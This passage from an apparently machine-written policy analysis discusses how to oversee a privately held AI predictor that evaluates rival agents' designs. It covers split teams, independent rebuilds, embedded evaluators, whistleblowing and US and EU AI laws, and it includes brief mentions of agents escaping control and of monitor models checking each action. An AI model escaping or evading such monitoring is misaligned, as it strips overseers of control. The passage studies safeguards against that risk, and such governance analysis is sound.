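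Forethought wants different human teams to control different stages of AI development, even after AI can do all of the work, and more than one person to review all the code. For a predictor, one group could assemble the dataset, another train the network and a third run the scaffold, so that no group could produce a biased answer without help from another. These rules take time to follow, so Forethought wants research on making them more efficient, because a company under pressure will keep an efficient control longer.

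### Rebuilding the predictor

The Scientist AI design allows an unusual check, which is to rebuild the predictor independently and compare the answers. The predictor's correct answers depend only on the prior, the dataset and the question, so two groups that start from the same prior and dataset and use enough computing power should get nearly the same answers. Suppose the holder's predictor gives a rival's agent a 40% chance of escaping and an independent rebuild gives it 10%. If that gap is much larger than the usual error of either system, the holder has probably altered its predictor or the context around it.

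Rebuilding the predictor from the holder's own data would reproduce any bias in that data. To find that bias, the other group would have to collect its own records and choose its own prior. The two predictors could then disagree only because two honest groups had made different choices. The groups would have to trace the difference to particular records or assumptions, which Scientist AI's explanations should make easier.

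The main obstacle to checking a predictor for bias is the cost of training a second one at full scale. A government could pay for a smaller rebuild and compare the two systems on a few thousand questions. The smaller system would make more mistakes, so the comparison could reveal a gap between predictions of 10% and 40%, but perhaps not between 10% and 13%. A holder could therefore pass the check by keeping its bias small.

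### People who can see and tell

Outside evaluators working inside the organisation could read the record, put their own queries to the predictor and ask staff why they ran particular queries. The rarer the abuse, the less likely random checks would be to find it. Suppose 50 of 10,000 sensitive queries a year are improper, and the evaluators examine 200 at random. They have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one improper query, but only about a 10% chance if five are improper. A holder could commit a few serious abuses a year with little risk of random checks catching them, so the evaluators would do better to concentrate on queries about rivals and on the days before a product launch.

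Even evaluators who find an abuse may be unable to act on it. If the holder pays them, grants their access and makes them sign confidentiality agreements, they may hesitate to report an abuse that isn't clearly illegal. They would be more useful if a regulator chose them and they could report to it without the holder's consent. They would also become a source of leaks, since a rival would pay well for what they know.

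Employees see more than evaluators do. If each employee who knows about an abuse independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99% with 100 employees but only 23% with five. Good legal protection raises the chance that each one reports, but replacing staff with AI agents leaves fewer employees to report. To compensate, Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. A predictor with no goals couldn't decide to do that, but the scaffold could send an alert when a query fell into a listed category, as long as the holder hadn't edited the list.

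A duty to share safety findings would work best with a fixed deadline and a named recipient, such as a government safety institute that warns the affected developers. The predictor's holder could evade the duty by not checking whether a training method is dangerous, which it has no need to know if its own agents don't use the method. The recipient could check such methods itself if it had the right to run its own safety queries on the predictor.

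### Sharing the profits

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that amount to a noticeable share of the world's output. Signing costs a company almost nothing, because few expect to earn that much. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so if the threshold were 1% of that, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed about $1.1 trillion, several times what any company has earned so far. At a rate of 20% above the threshold, a company with a profit of $1.6 trillion would owe $100 billion.

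Sharing profits would make it less tempting to misuse the predictor for money, and it might make racing developers more careful. In the model of racing teams, developers take more care when they mind a rival's success less, and they should mind it less if they will get part of the rival's profits. But the clause would not deter a holder that wants power, and its profit threshold is too high to affect ordinary abuses, such as copying a design to win a $50 million contract. A company could also keep its profits under the threshold for years by spending the money on chips.

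Forethought admits that a determined leader could try to remove any of these controls, but expects some to survive, such as government oversight, which a company can't cancel by itself. It also points out that laws are harder to adopt than internal policies but also harder to undo.

### What current laws and pledges cover

Current laws on advanced AI mostly concern models that a company releases, so they may not clearly cover a predictor that its developer uses only internally. The table lists seven laws and pledges, including a White House agreement and two companies' promises to admit outside evaluators.

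| Law or pledge | Whom it covers | Does internal use count? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Usually not, if it is purely internal | The European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with most duties on those with high revenue | Yes, for catastrophic risk | The state's Attorney General, and safety staff who suffer retaliation |
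| California SB 813 | Auditors that want the state's approval | Only if the developer chooses an audit | Nobody can compel an audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Probably, for catastrophic risk | The state's Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with annual audits for large ones | Yes, for catastrophic risk | The state's Attorney General |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Possibly | Nobody |
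| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | Nobody outside the companies |

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. The duties begin when a provider places the model on the EU market, which includes building it into a product that the provider sells there. According to the act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs), a model doesn't count as placed on the market if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its predictor only helps its engineers think, but that argument would be weaker if the predictor also ran as a guardrail in a product on sale in Europe. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

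California's SB 53 regulates more of what a company does internally. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in an online collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a broad, general model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

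The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, after a model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, attacked computers or committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. None of the hard cases meets this definition by itself. If a false verdict ruined a rival, the rival's shareholders could lose billions, but the law excludes lost share value. The law's ban on misleading statements about risk covers what a developer says about its own models, not about a rival's.

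SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a model. The law defines deploying as making the model available to a third party, so a predictor used only within the company doesn't require a report. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe the reason and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state's records about risks from internal use are exempt from public records requests.

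Most of these duties probably would not apply to LawZero. Even if the money from Canada and Germany counted as revenue and all of it arrived in one year, it would fall well short of $500 million. The duties might not apply to a federal agency either, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

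Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and they can't exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The law does protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. An engineer on a product team who saw a rival's design being passed around would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations.

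New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law in most respects, and its final version probably treats internal use similarly. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office said that penalties could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the New York law has no provisions on whistleblowers, and neither New York nor California requires independent audits.

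Under SB 315, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says the auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can impose confidentiality rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that payment can't depend on the result. A competitor would struggle to qualify as an auditor under those rules. Illinois also requires large developers to send the state summaries of internal-use risk every three months, according to Cooley (2026). Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties like New York's, and a wronged rival has no right to sue under it, according to Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments.

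DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois audit as an audit of compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks. If a company that controls a predictor has a framework that says nothing about rivals' designs, the auditor could read everything and still correctly report that the company had followed its framework. If the company wrote its internal rules on sensitive queries into the framework, the auditor could check whether it followed them, and in California a company that fails to comply with its own framework can face a penalty.

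California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria, and developers don't have to hire one. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day to set up a registry of AI auditors. Developers have only a modest incentive to use an approved auditor, because an audit counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system but doesn't settle the case.

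A holder might apply to become one of these auditors, because a predictor of agent designs would be very useful for the job. SB 813 requires the state to consider whether an auditor is independent of the company it assesses and how it manages conflicts of interest, but it doesn't expressly bar an auditor that competes with that company. The state could bar such auditors when it writes the criteria, and it probably should, because an approved auditor with its own products would regularly receive competitors' designs.

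The White House accord of September 2026 covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but not LawZero, which didn't sign. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor could examine a predictor used only in-house, but the signatories don't have to allow this.

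The pledges on embedded evaluators come closer to the rules needed for a predictor. Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to it. ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see a predictor that its developer never releases. Their value would depend on whether they could read the record of queries and on who could dismiss them. Both companies have changed their safety policies before, and either could withdraw its pledge.

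### One design query under all the rules

Suppose that in 2029 a large American company runs a predictor in-house and checks rivals' designs for a fee. It has adopted all the controls described above and written them into its published framework. A rival submits an agent in which a second model checks each action. The rival trained the second model on different examples from the agent's so that the two don't make the same mistakes.

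The rival sends the encrypted design to the separate checking organisation. A machine there confirms that the hash of the predictor's weights matches the copies that outsiders keep. Because the query concerns a rival, four of the five approvers must agree. The scaffold records the full context and runs the query, and the predictor gives the agent a 70% chance of doing its job and a 1% chance of escaping. The guardrail detects no harm in releasing the answer. That evening, the outsiders receive the latest hash of the record. The rival gets its result, and the checking organisation deletes its working copy of the design, leaving one encrypted entry in the record that only the evaluators can open.

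The company's chief executive now wants that design. Copying the file would leave traces, but one of the human checkers used to work for the company and mentions over dinner with a former colleague that it might be worth looking at how the checking model learns. The company's engineers then ask their predictor about agents whose checking models learn from separate examples. The query doesn't mention the rival, so it needs no special approval. A good evaluator might notice from the record that the engineers asked the question nine days after the rival's submission. But honest engineers could have had the same idea, since a checking model that misses the same errors as its agent is a well-known problem.

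No law on AI would clearly apply. No catastrophic risk is involved, so the company's quarterly summaries needn't mention it. The Illinois auditor could report a breach of the framework, but only with proof that the conversation took place. The rival's best remedy may be an ordinary lawsuit for theft of trade secrets, in which a court could order the company to produce the record. The lawsuit would take years, and the company's product would already be on sale by then.

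The company could gain time without a leak. Suppose the checking organisation takes six weeks to review each rival's design but two days to review the company's. Even if every verdict and every entry in the record were accurate, the rival would lose six weeks, more than a third of a four-month lead. The rules would need to set the same deadline for everyone and require the organisation to publish its waiting times.

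If leaks and delays weren't enough, the chief executive could try to evade or change the rules. An executive with full access to the machines might copy the weights and run them somewhere with no record, guardrail or approvers. Controls that bind senior staff make this harder, and it would probably take several people's help. Changing the framework is legal and less risky. SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public could learn of a weaker rule a month after the company began to use it. Legislators could instead require notice before a change takes effect, for example 90 days, to give evaluators, rivals and the company's own staff time to object.
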